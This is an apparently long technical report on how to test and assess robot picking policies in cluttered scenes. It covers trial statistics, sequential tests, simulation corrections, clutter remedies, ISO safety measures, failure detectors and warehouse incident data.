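Changes in the surroundings can lower a policy's success rate more than repeating the trials does. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested the unchanged 72% policy from four of the same positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials from those positions, but it failed all eight new ones. A test result therefore applies to a particular set-up as well as a particular policy, and a robot moved to another bay may need at least a short retest.

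Vincent and colleagues write that their bounds are invalid if the lighting changes between trials, for instance at sunset, or if testers continue until enough trials have gone well. If the robot will work in the evening, the sampling plan should include evenings from the start and assign trials to times of day at random.

### Scene classes, new versions and repeated failures

An assessor who divides the site's scenes into ten classes must decide whether the failure limit applies to the site as a whole or to each class. To show a limit of 1 in 100 for the whole site, 299 picks without a failure are enough, if they are drawn in proportion to how often each class occurs. If every class must meet the limit, each needs its own 299 picks without a failure, or 2,990 in total.

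Even with that total, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong when the robot's failure rate is exactly at the limit, so with ten such classes the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the assessor can allow only 0.5% for each class, which raises the number to 528 picks per class and 5,280 in total. It often makes more sense to set a strict limit only for the classes where a failure could hurt someone. A class that makes up a tenth of picks and contains only soft packets might have a limit of 1 in 20, which takes 59 picks without a failure.

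The same correction applies when a vendor tests ten versions of a policy and submits the one that did best. If each version fails on average once in 100 picks, there is again about a 40% chance that at least one gets through 299 picks without a failure. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows that a bound for the best of several policies needs such a correction to remain valid. The assessor should ask how many versions the vendor tested, or run the final test on one version the vendor named in advance.

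A new version of the policy also needs new evidence. Retraining may fix the failures found in testing but introduce others, and the old trials can't reveal those. If the hospital robot's vendor sent out a new policy every month, proving the limit of 1 in 365 each time would take about 13,100 failure-free fetches a year. The robot makes only 36,500 fetches a year. A buyer can ask for fewer updates, or for a smaller test in which both versions attempt the same scenes. That test can catch a large drop in performance, but it would usually miss a rise in wrong-object picks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300.

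Rerunning failed trials is a less obvious problem. A tester may decide that a failure was unfair because the bin was slightly askew, and run the trial again. If the tester does this after every failure and records only the second result, a robot that fails in 3% of picks appears to fail in 0.09%. It would then pass the 299-pick test 76% of the time, compared with about one time in 9,000 if every failure counted. The test plan should list the events that void a trial, such as a power cut, and the report should include every trial the tester started.

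A robot that succeeds in 80% of attempts and may try three times will complete 99.2% of orders, if its attempts are independent. That figure is fair for the task claim, since the buyer cares whether the shampoo arrives. For the handling claim, the assessor should instead count dangerous failures over all attempts, because each attempt is another chance to break a jar and a later success does not repair it.

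### Who decides whether a trial succeeded

Some trials are hard to classify even for experts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that had to pour ice into a sink. It poured the ice, then hesitated with the cup above the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three authors watching called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write detailed success criteria and that somebody else apply them without knowing which policy is running.

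Automatic scoring in a simulator removes the disagreement, but someone still has to choose the scoring rule. *ManipScope* (2026) tested seven systems in 35 trials each. When the minimum contact force for a simulated touch rose from 0.1 to 1 newton, the number of trials in which each system went for the correct target changed by one to three. This reversed the order of two systems, with π0.5 leading G0.5 by 19 to 18 at the lower threshold and trailing by 18 to 21 at the higher one.

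Testers with thousands of trials to score increasingly give the videos to a vision-language model. Guru and colleagues had models classify each attempt as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The best result for any model on a single policy's videos was about 63%, and the averages ranged from 28% to 52%. Gemini 3.1 labeled more than half of the trials in which the gripper touched nothing as attempted grasps.

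Deciding only between success and failure is easier. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved but much worse when it depended on contact, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to call the attempt a success, and longer reasoning did not help. Cropping the image to the relevant area improved the best model by about two points.

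Five of the 13 models were trained specifically to spot robot failures, and all five did worse than every general model except the smallest. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a better result for a specialised judge, which reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new videos of the robot model it was trained on. On videos from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, however, it ranked attempts slightly less well than the model it was built from (AUC 0.890 against 0.900). A vendor's accuracy figure for its own judge on its own robot may therefore not hold at the buyer's site.

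Judges also make different kinds of errors. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with people on 78 of 100 real clips. It called only 10% of failures successes, but it missed about a third of the successes. If that pattern held elsewhere, a robot with a true success rate of 90% would score about 60%, and one that always failed would score 10%. An assessor can reverse the error with

true rate = (reported rate − 0.10) / 0.56

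where 0.56 is the share of successes the judge recognises (0.66) minus the share of failures it mistakes for successes (0.10). But the correction enlarges the random error as well, by a factor of 1.8, so the test needs about three times as many trials for the same precision.

For rare failures, the judge's miss rate is the important figure. If the judge misses one failure in ten, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 332 clean trials instead of 299, and if it misses half of them it takes 598. These corrections require a miss rate measured on similar failures, but the published tests cover whether the robot did its task, not whether a judge would notice that the arm had brushed a glass jar. The results on contact are discouraging. People can watch every clip in a test of a few hundred picks. For longer tests, a force sensor, a barcode reader at the exit or a daily count of fallen items will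 probably give a more reliable record of the events that matter for safety.

### Stopping a test early

Real trials take time, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary statistical test is valid only if they check the results once, after completing the planned number of trials. If they check ten times along the way and stop as soon as the difference seems significant, the risk of declaring a difference between equal policies rises from 5% to about 19%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials after an inconclusive result also raises this risk.

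STEP is a sequential test, so the tester can check the results after every pair of trials. The tester sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, the test concludes that the new policy is better, concludes that it is not, or continues to another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a conclusion. STEP spreads the permitted 5% error rate over all the checks and sets its stopping points to keep the expected number of trials low. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

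Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to graded scores, such as half a point for grasping the target without placing it. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of the evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials it multiplies the total by

1 + ξ(new score − old score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results. If ξ is 0.5, the total grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and it halves when the reverse happens. If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better with a 5% risk of error, no matter how often anyone has looked. At ξ = 0.5, eight wins in a row would be enough.

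On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success or failure. The savings are smallest when two policies perform almost equally. In clutter, some graded scoring rules might give partial credit to a robot that neatly grasps the conditioner instead of the shampoo, so the buyer should check what earns points.

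The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% false-positive risk among them, which makes real differences harder to detect. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a method that reassigns risk from one comparison to others as the test proceeds and can use simulation results as a starting point.

None of these methods lets a robot pass a no-failure test in fewer picks. A robot that fails in 1% of picks has a 13% chance of completing 200 picks without a failure, so a rule that accepted robots after 200 such picks would accept this one too often. Early stopping does shorten the test for bad robots. If the plan allows no failures, the test ends at the first one, which comes after about 20 picks on average for a robot that fails in 5% of picks.

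### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials if the tester measures how far the simulator is wrong. SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, starts with a small number of real trials and copies each scene into a simulator. It then runs many more simulated scenes. The estimate of the real success rate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

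If the robot scores 80% in simulation, and its real scores in the paired scenes average 10 points below its simulated ones, the estimated real score is 70%. The method also gives a confidence interval that stays valid even with a poor simulator, though it will be wide.

The researchers tested this with a real arm that picked up about 120 toy kitchen items and other small objects. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 more simulated objects, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. It would have taken about 80 real trials to get an interval that narrow without simulation, so simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For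 a version of π0 with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

In a third test, also of π0, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The robot started from positions where it did well with most objects, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. Simulation improves the estimate only if the correction term varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, that requires a correlation above 0.5. A buyer can tell from the first few dozen pairs of real and simulated scores whether the extra simulations are worth running.

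The method estimates an average score, so it is useful mainly for the task claim. If a robot drops a glass jar once in 1,000 picks, 60 real trials will most likely include no drop. The correction then cannot reveal whether the simulator underestimates drops. Kim's simulator would underestimate them because its suction cup never lets go. For failures that rare, the assessor still needs thousands of real picks.

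## Remedies for clutter and independent safeguards

When a robot fails its planned trials, the vendor can train the policy further, change the images it receives, or replace it with a planner. In published studies, all three remedies raise success rates in clutter, some by a lot. However, few of the studies report collisions, and some remedies hide from the policy objects that the arm could still hit. The buyer therefore also needs safeguards that work when the policy is wrong.

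### Training on cluttered scenes

The most direct remedy is to train the policy on cluttered scenes. Rasouli and colleagues had fine-tuned π0 only on demonstrations at clear tables before the 216 real trials described earlier. They then recorded another 45 demonstrations per skill with distractors arranged differently from those in the test scenes. They fine-tuned the model on both sets and repeated the test.

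| Share of the 216 trials | Clear tables only | Cluttered scenes added |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47% | 65% |
| Success without touching a distractor | 33% | 48% |
| Collision with a distractor | 38% | 27% |
| Failure to grasp the target | 29% | 23% |

The gain in success is far larger than chance would explain, but the drop in grasp failures could be due to chance. The robot still hit something in more than a quarter of trials, and successes that involved a collision did not become rarer (14% of trials before, 17% after).

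This partly supports Guru and colleagues' suspicion that policies fail in clutter because they were trained on clear scenes. However, the second version also learned from twice as many demonstrations. Without a version trained on 45 extra clear-table demonstrations, it is unclear how much of the gain came from clutter and how much from the additional demonstrations. The researchers doubt that more data would be enough, because the gain was modest even in a laboratory with a fixed set of distractors.

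### Removing distractors from the image

Another approach is to make a cluttered scene look like the clear ones in training. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called OBEYED-VLA that does this before the policy acts. Segmentation software outlines the objects in the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Using numbered outlines in the fixed camera's image, a vision-language model selects the objects that the instruction involves, such as the ketchup and the bin, and then finds the same objects in the wrist image. Another model estimates the distance to each visible point. The system then blanks out everything except the selected objects and passes only their depth images to the policy.

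The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 2,000 demonstrations with one object on the table. In 100 real trials with an unfamiliar target among four unfamiliar distractors, it succeeded in 11% without the system and 78% with it. A variant that kept the colour images and skipped the depth step reached 70%, so most of the gain came from removing the other objects.

OBEYED-VLA also made the robot better at refusing to pick up the wrong object. When the only object on the table was not the one in the instruction, the robot left it alone in about 95% of trials, compared with about 40% for π0.5 and 10% to 15% for the other VLAs, probably because the system found no target to show the policy. A full shelf would be a harder test because it has many more objects that the model could mistake for the missing one.

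*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes CGVD, a method that paints over distractors in the robot's camera images. CGVD takes the target and destination from the instruction ("put spoon on towel"). A segmentation model searches the first camera image for both, and for a list of likely distractors such as forks and spatulas. Because the model may label a spatula as a spoon, the software subtracts its confidence in the distractor label from its confidence in the target label. An object with a confidence of 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula scores −0.3, so the software will probably choose the real spoon. An image-editing model replaces the distractors with background, and the policy uses that background for the rest of the attempt.

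Song and colleagues tested CGVD in SIMPLER, with 200 trials per condition. When the table held 18 objects similar to the spoon, CGVD raised π0's success rate from 43% to 77.5%. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, erasing the clutter gave worse results than leaving it in. They suggest that the other objects had helped the policy judge positions, and that the editing sometimes distorted the scene.

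*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to decide which objects matter and, when the policy is a VLA, paints over the rest. In LIBERO tasks where the robot had to move one particular bowl, adding extra bowls cut π0.5's success from 85% to 50%. LENS raised it to 69% over 100 trials, using perfect object outlines supplied by the simulator. On a real arm, where the system had to find the outlines itself, π0.5 picked the right toy fruit in 18 of 40 trials with LENS and 2 of 40 without.

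### Comparing predictions with and without the target

Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, leave the policy's live image alone. Their method runs the policy twice, once on the live image and once on a comparison image without the target, and combines the two predictions:

movement = v(without) + w × (v(live) − v(without))

Here v is the policy's prediction and w is the weight on the difference. Suppose the policy predicts a movement of 4 cm to the right from the live image but, because of a learned bias, 2 cm to the left from the comparison image. With w = 1.25, the combined movement is −2 + 1.25 × 6 = 5.5 cm to the right. To prepare the policy for the comparison image, the researchers erased the target from 10% of its training images.

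With w = 1, the formula gives v(live), so the second prediction has no effect and any gain over π0.5 comes from the retraining. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 95.2% of trials, the retrained policy with w = 1 in 97.05%, and the same policy with w = 1.25 in 97.45%. Most of the gain came from the retraining. With w = 15, success fell to about 52%, probably because the formula exaggerated the movements.

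The evidence that TAG helps with distractors in particular is mixed. On LIBERO-Plus, it raised π0.5's average from 81.4% to 87.2%, mainly because the policy handled moved cameras and image noise better. The Layout score, which covers added objects, rose only from 85.5% to 87.0%. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark where the robot must pick one playing card or tile from among similar ones, average success rose from 29% to 55%. However, the paper gives two different sets of results by task for the same method, and only one of them averages to 55%.

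The comparison images that worked best were an empty background and a plain black image. Neither contains distractors, so the subtraction removes the policy's default behavior in an empty scene rather than the effect of a distractor that resembles the target.

### Planning around the clutter

A planner can ignore an object as a target but still treat it as an obstacle, as the version of LENS for planners does. The robot cannot pick up or move the objects that the language model leaves out, but they stay in the collision check. The modular system in *TiPToP*, described earlier, also plans a path around the objects in the scene, but it observes the scene only once, so its plan does not account for a hand that enters the bin afterward.

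Another version of LENS, for controllers that push objects across a table, drops the ignored objects from its contact calculations. Liao and colleagues think that the first selection sometimes left out an object that mattered. When an attempt fails, the system queries the language model again, and by the third round it had succeeded in 80% of trials on a real robot. Retrying after a failure is acceptable with plastic letters, but if the missing object is a glass jar, the failed attempt may break it.

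| Remedy | Test | Success without | Success with | Hidden from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on clutter | real arm, 216 trials | 47% | 65% | nothing |
| OBEYED-VLA | real arm, 100 trials | 11% | 78% | all but the selected objects |
| CGVD | simulation, 200 trials | 43% | 77.5% | listed kinds of distractor |
| LENS with a VLA | simulation, 100 trials | 50% | 69% | objects that GPT-4o leaves out |
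| TAG | simulation (LIBERO-Plus) | 81% | 87% | nothing |
| *TiPToP* in place of a VLA | real arm, 45 trials | 27% | 60% | not applicable |

The tasks and starting points differ, so the table does not rank the remedies.

### What a hidden glass or hand can still do

When a method erases a glass from the image, the arm can still knock over the real glass in the bin, and the policy has no information that could lead it around the glass. Erasing a worker's hand is more serious. OBEYED-VLA blanks out everything that the instruction does not involve, which would include the hand. CGVD protects only the target, the destination and the robot from its editing. A hand that reached into a place where a distractor had been would disappear behind the painted background, while the same hand a few centimetres away would stay visible.

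None of the papers on OBEYED-VLA, CGVD, LENS or TAG appears to report a trial with a hand or a breakable object in the arm's way. They mostly report success rates, which could rise even as collisions increase. Vo and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to later work. In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) accept robustness as safety evidence only when it is explicitly tied to reducing a hazard, avoiding an unsafe state or keeping a failure from spreading. Only the fine-tuning result comes close to meeting that standard, because collisions fell, but its collision measure counted a light touch on a packet the same as a broken jar.

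Erasure may take away very little protection. In simulation, π0 collided with distractors in 84% of trials even though they were visible in its images, and nobody has shown that an ordinary VLA would steer around a hand. The risk assessment should therefore not count on the policy to protect people, whether or not its images are complete. Erasure may still increase collisions with goods, which an assessor can measure by running the same scenes with and without it.

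The results for TAG suggest that it is hard to keep updating the edited image to account for a hand that arrives late. When Zhou and colleagues erased the target from every new comparison image instead of using a fixed one, success on the long LIBERO tasks fell from 97% to about 13%. They attribute the drop to small editing errors that differed from one image to the next. A frozen background avoids these errors, but it is out of date as soon as anything moves.

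The safest arrangement for clutter is probably that of the planner version of LENS, which uses one list of objects to choose the target and a complete list to avoid collisions. An assessor should ask for the images the policy actually received and include trials with a dummy hand and a glass placed between the gripper and the target.

### New parts and new failures

Each remedy adds software that can fail in its own way. When Song and colleagues removed CGVD's label-comparison step, success fell from 77.5% to 65%, partly because CGVD sometimes erased the real spoon. Such a mistake lasts for the whole attempt because CGVD edits the background only once. OBEYED-VLA is least reliable in dense clutter, where it is most needed, because its segmentation software can merge two neighbouring objects into one outline and pass the policy the target together with whatever covers it.

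The additions also take time. OBEYED-VLA initially needed 0.78 seconds to compute each set of movements, compared with 0.15 seconds for π0 alone. After the researchers shortened this computation, a whole attempt took about 30 seconds, versus 26 with π0 alone. CGVD needs almost five seconds before the first movement.

Adding such a remedy changes how the robot behaves, even if the policy's parameters stay the same, so the robot needs new trials just as it would after retraining. Vendors may still present the remedy as an accessory that leaves the policy unchanged. Song and colleagues call theirs "training-free", and Liao and colleagues call LENS "plug-and-play". The robot also needs new trials when a supplier updates the language model behind the remedy, so the contract should require the vendor to announce such updates.

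### Distance, speed and force

The safeguards that protect people from the arm should not depend on the policy. A VLA would also be too slow to protect them. In tests by Vo and colleagues, the robot carried out ten movement commands, about a second of motion, before the policy received a new image.

ISO 10218 describes two common ways for a robot to share space with people. *Power and force limiting* keeps the force of any contact low enough not to injure. It works in any amount of clutter because the arm does not have to recognise what it touches. But it offers little protection if the gripper holds a needle or a broken jar, which can cut at low force. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows the arm as a person approaches and stops it before they can touch. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual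 formula for the highest speed at which the arm may move toward the person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here d is the distance between the arm and the person, v_h is the person's approach speed, T is the system's reaction time, a is the arm's braking rate, and C is the minimum distance that must always remain. With the researchers' values (v_h = 1.6 metres a second, T = 0.15 seconds, a = 2.5 metres per second squared and C = 0.25 metres), the arm may move at up to 1.4 metres a second when the person is 2 metres away and 0.56 when the person is 1 metre away, and it must stop at 0.49 metres. A worker standing beside the bin would keep such an arm stopped much of the time, so a packing bench may need a guard or force limiting instead.

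The distance has to come from a sensor that the policy cannot influence. A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and signals the arm to stop when anything enters a marked zone. It does not need to tell a hand from a packet, so look-alikes cannot confuse it, but it misses whatever is above or below its plane. Safety-rated cameras cover a volume. IEC TS 61496-4-3 (2022) sets requirements for vision-based protective devices, and Parma and colleagues credit it with bringing certified systems for tracking people to the market. A buyer should check the smallest body part that a device is certified to detect, since one that reliably detects a torso may miss a hand. The buyer should also ask how the device behaves when goods or shelves block its view.

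These devices do not support the handling claim, which still needs barcode checks and limits on what goes into the bin.

### Filters that correct the robot's movements

A *control filter* sits between the policy and the motors and changes any command that would break a stated limit. The filter that Parma and colleagues built predicts how close the arm and the person would come if the arm braked now, taking into account whether the person is speeding up. If h is that predicted distance minus C, the filter requires

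rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant. With γ = 9.65, the margin may shrink by at most about 1 metre a second when it is 10 cm, and by at most about 0.1 when it is 1 cm. Every two milliseconds, the software looks for the movement that stays closest to the planned one and meets this condition. It can slow the arm or let it deviate from its path within limits. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, the arm completed 789 laps of its task, compared with 41 under the usual formula.

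The researchers conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee depends on accurate measurements and on what the arm can physically do. In a test with a real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving toward the person while the separation was below the limit. The person had approached faster than the filter estimated, and the arm could not reverse at once. The researchers suggest a larger C, which would also make the arm stop more often. The software also failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of its cycles. At 500 cycles a second, that is about seven times an hour, and each time the arm repeated its previous command for one cycle.

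Clutter affects such a filter by interfering with its sensor. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the person's body with a camera and used radar as a cross-check. If packets cover a worker's forearm, the tracker may misplace or lose the wrist, and the filter then keeps the arm away from the wrong point. The calculation covers only the person, so it would not keep the arm from hitting a glass jar.

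### Detecting failures and asking a person

A *runtime failure detector* monitors the robot and raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong. Some detectors are vision-language models trained on robot failures. Vo and colleagues note that these need extensive training for each task. Other detectors stop the robot when the policy seems uncertain, a kind of intervention that Kim and colleagues consider one of the field's immature areas.

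False alarms limit how useful a detector is when failures are rare. Suppose a robot makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 picks, and its detector catches 90% of these mistakes but also stops 2% of good picks. In 10,000 picks, it would catch nine of the ten mistakes and raise about 200 false alarms. Staff who find nothing wrong after 200 of 209 alarms may start to dismiss them without looking. An alarm also comes too late if the object has already left the gripper. An assessor should ask for the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the time from the first sign of trouble to the stop.

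A simpler rule is to hand difficult picks to a person before the robot tries them. If the hypothetical warehouse arm described earlier passed every pick with six or more close neighbours to staff, its wrong picks would fall from 0.92% to 0.42% of all orders. At 500 orders an hour, staff would make 50 picks by hand each hour. The trigger can be a count of objects near the target, which does not depend on the policy's confidence. This matters because a policy can assign high confidence to the wrong bottle, just as some trackers keep reporting high confidence after switching targets.

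### When failure rates can be multiplied

The earlier barcode example multiplied the failure rates of a policy and its checker. By the same method, if a policy picks the wrong item once in 200 picks and its checker misses one wrong item in 100, a wrong item gets through once in 20,000 picks. The formula that holds in every case is

P(wrong item gets through) = P(policy picks wrong item) × P(checker misses it, given that the policy picked it)

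The second factor equals the checker's ordinary miss rate only if the checker is independent of the policy, meaning it does no worse on the policy's mistakes than on wrong items in general.

Suppose the checker is a second camera model that misses 10% of look-alikes and catches every other wrong item. The vendor tested it on randomly chosen wrong items, 10% of which were look-alikes, so it missed 1%. But look-alikes account for 80% of the policy's actual mistakes, because they confuse the policy too. The checker therefore misses 8% of those mistakes, and a wrong item gets through once in 2,500 picks. At 500 picks an hour, that is every five hours instead of every 40. In the tests described above, three VLAs failed in the same scenes more often than chance would predict, which suggests that models share mistakes in practice.

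Shared equipment has a similar effect. If the policy and the checker use the same camera, and a smear on the lens makes both fail on one pick in 1,000, wrong items will get through at least that often, however good both models are on clean images. A separate sensor that works on another principle, such as a barcode reader or a scale, removes this problem, although a scale cannot distinguish two bottles of equal weight.

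An assessor can measure the second factor directly by testing the checker on mistakes the policy has made. To show a miss rate below 1%, the checker must catch 299 such mistakes without a miss. A policy that errs once in 200 picks would need about 60,000 picks to produce that many, so it is quicker to note which items the policy confuses and place those in front of the checker.

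## Assessing a warehouse picking robot

Much of the detailed evidence on how warehouse robots perform at work comes from Amazon's robotics researchers. They have a commercial interest in the results, but they count failures that laboratory studies tend to ignore, such as dropped items and damaged goods.

### What goes wrong at work

The most informative account, *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), describes a robot that does the reverse of picking, putting goods into crowded fabric compartments like those Vulcan picks from. People reviewed 100,000 attempts it made in a working warehouse.

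| Outcome | All attempts | Robot used free space | Robot pushed other items aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item not placed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

An attempt counted as a defect if something fell to the floor, which Amazon calls "amnesty" (3.8% of all attempts), if the robot damaged an item (0.24%), or if it left a problem for later (0.8%), such as an item hanging out of its compartment. The robot pushed items aside in a fifth of its attempts, but those attempts accounted for 40% of the defects.

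In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour on average, slightly fewer than the 243 that people stowed on the same floor. At that rate, each robot would damage an item about every hour and a half, and would drop or dislodge about ten items an hour that someone would have to pick up. Over a quarter of the damage came from falls, 14% from books bending during insertion, and 10% from the gripper crushing light boxes. The damage rate counts creased books and broken glass alike.

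The rate also depends on which items the robot is given. A person checks each item first and holds back some, including liquids, and the designers aimed for the robot to handle only 80% of the warehouse's items. A picking arm that also has to handle liquids such as shampoo and drain cleaner may do worse.

Other Amazon papers cover Robin, an arm that uses suction to lift parcels from a cluttered conveyor belt. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin arms moved more than 200 million parcels with a success rate of 98%. It also compares six ways of choosing the next parcel over 6.9 million picks, with success rates of only 90.6% to 93.7%. One of the six closely resembles the method behind the 98% and scored 92.8%, so the two figures probably use different definitions of failure. *Pick Planning Strategies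 for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet later handled up to 6 million parcels a day. Even at a 98% success rate, about 120,000 picks would fail on a day with 6 million parcels.

Robin cannot pick the wrong parcel, because it is allowed to take any parcel it can reach, but it can lift two at once. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) compared new software with old on test cells like Robin's, with a million picks for each. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, or about 4,300 fewer per million, but double picks rose from 0.84% to 0.89%, or about 500 more per million. The rise in double picks is small, but larger than chance would explain. A buyer who looked only at missed picks would see an improvement and overlook the slight increase in parcels sent to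 the wrong place.

Hidden items seem to make picking harder in the field too. In the data Wang and colleagues used to train Amazon's item-picking model, about one pick in 12 failed when most targets were uncovered. In a smaller set with many partly hidden targets, almost one in five failed. The robot also chose its suction points at random in the smaller set, so clutter explains only part of the difference.

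Outside Amazon, *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) reports on a robot that stocked 724 items on supermarket shelves. The robot placed more than 98% of the items correctly but completed only 61 of 70 tasks in full, and one task needed a person to step in. All the picking failures came from misclassified objects, so a better gripper would not have prevented them.

### What cameras miss in a full tote

Mitash, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *ARMBench*, a dataset of images and videos from more than 235,000 picks by an Amazon suction arm, covering over 190,000 different products in their real packaging. They also trained simple models as a starting point for others.

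The first model outlined the objects in a tote. It scored 0.95 out of 1 with up to five objects in view and 0.38 with more than 26. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.25 on images from a different warehouse. A vendor's outlining score from one site may therefore not apply at another.

A second test measured how often software could identify the product the arm had picked by comparing pictures of it with stored pictures of everything in the tote. The best method was right 77% of the time using pictures taken before the pick, and 80% when it also had pictures of the item in the air. Barcode scanners supplied the correct answers, and when no scanner could read a code, a person scanned the item by hand. A barcode check therefore needs a rule for items that can't be scanned automatically, and the safe rule is to hold them back.

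The detectors for damaged packaging and double picks were much less accurate than a warehouse needs. Mitash and colleagues say that operators typically want a detector to catch over 95% of defects and raise false alarms on under 1% of good picks. The image model caught 73% of packaging defects and 34% of double picks, and it raised false alarms on 5% of good picks. At 600 picks an hour, that is about 30 false alarms an hour, compared with about six at a 1% rate.

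These models date from 2023. Newer ones may do better, but they can still get the reason for a failure wrong. In an example from *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026), the cover came off a book during a pick. The model correctly reported a failure but blamed it first on a collision and then on a misplaced item. If a vendor sorts its incident log with such a model, some damage may appear under the wrong category.

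A buyer can use ARMBench to test a vendor's vision software, but not to estimate the arm's defect rate, because the researchers assembled the defect examples separately from the normal ones. The buyer has to measure that rate during ordinary work.

### Injuries and who is exposed

In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which contains the irritant in pepper spray. According to the record in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and another 30 received treatment at the scene. The record does not identify the machine's maker or establish that a camera error was involved. Still, the accident shows that damage to one item can injure people far from the machine. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no such harm, so a buyer should not rely on company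 filings to learn about accidents.

National counts of robot accidents are hard to compare. *Robot hazards* (2018) cites US safety-agency data showing at least 33 deaths and injuries from industrial robots in the 30 years to 2014. It also cites a 2013 publication that puts accidents in Germany alone at more than 100 a year. American robots were surely not that much safer, so the two sources must count different things.

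*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) gives several reasons why workplace injuries go unrecorded. Workers may fear reporting them. Many systems count only injuries that lead to time off, which workers may be unable to afford. Some people do not connect a health problem with their job.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Most Finnish robots worked in small cells, where production required people to do simple tasks within the arm's reach. The warehouse workers in the most similar position are those who clear jams and collect fallen goods. Maintenance staff may also have to stand near the arm while moving it under power. Workers at the next bench are exposed to breakage and fumes, and people elsewhere in the building are exposed to items that fall from a badly packed shelf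 hours later.

### When a fence is enough

An operator may argue that a fence makes the robot safe even if it fails in clutter. If nobody can reach the arm, a failed pick wastes time and money but cannot hurt anyone.

A buyer can treat a picking robot's clutter score as a matter for the commercial contract, rather than as safety evidence, if four conditions are met. The arm must stop whenever someone enters its cell. Nothing harmful can leave the cell, including shards, liquids and fumes. Either the goods would not injure someone who received the wrong one, or a reliable check must catch the mistake. Finally, items must stay where the robot puts them. An arm that sorts soft parcels in a closed cell may well meet these conditions.

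The shampoo bin does not qualify, because it also holds glass and drain cleaner. A mesh fence would not have contained the bear repellent.

Clutter also affects how often people enter the cell. If a picking arm dropped items as often as the stowing robot, and people had to go in to fetch one dropped item in ten, they would enter about 20 times in a 20-hour day. A hazard analysis that assumed one entry a week would then be wrong for this cell. Each entry relies on the stop working and on people following the procedure. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) notes that the standards require the hazard analysis to cover workers' mistakes as well as normal work.

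### What one robot can prove

Suppose the warehouse arm makes 600 picks an hour for 20 hours a day. It would take two and a half days to make the 29,956 picks needed to rule out a dangerous failure rate of one in 10,000. If the arm makes ten picks from each tote, and the outcomes of picks from the same tote have a correlation of 0.2, the test takes about a week. An arm with a rate just below one in 10,000 could still have more than one dangerous failure a day.

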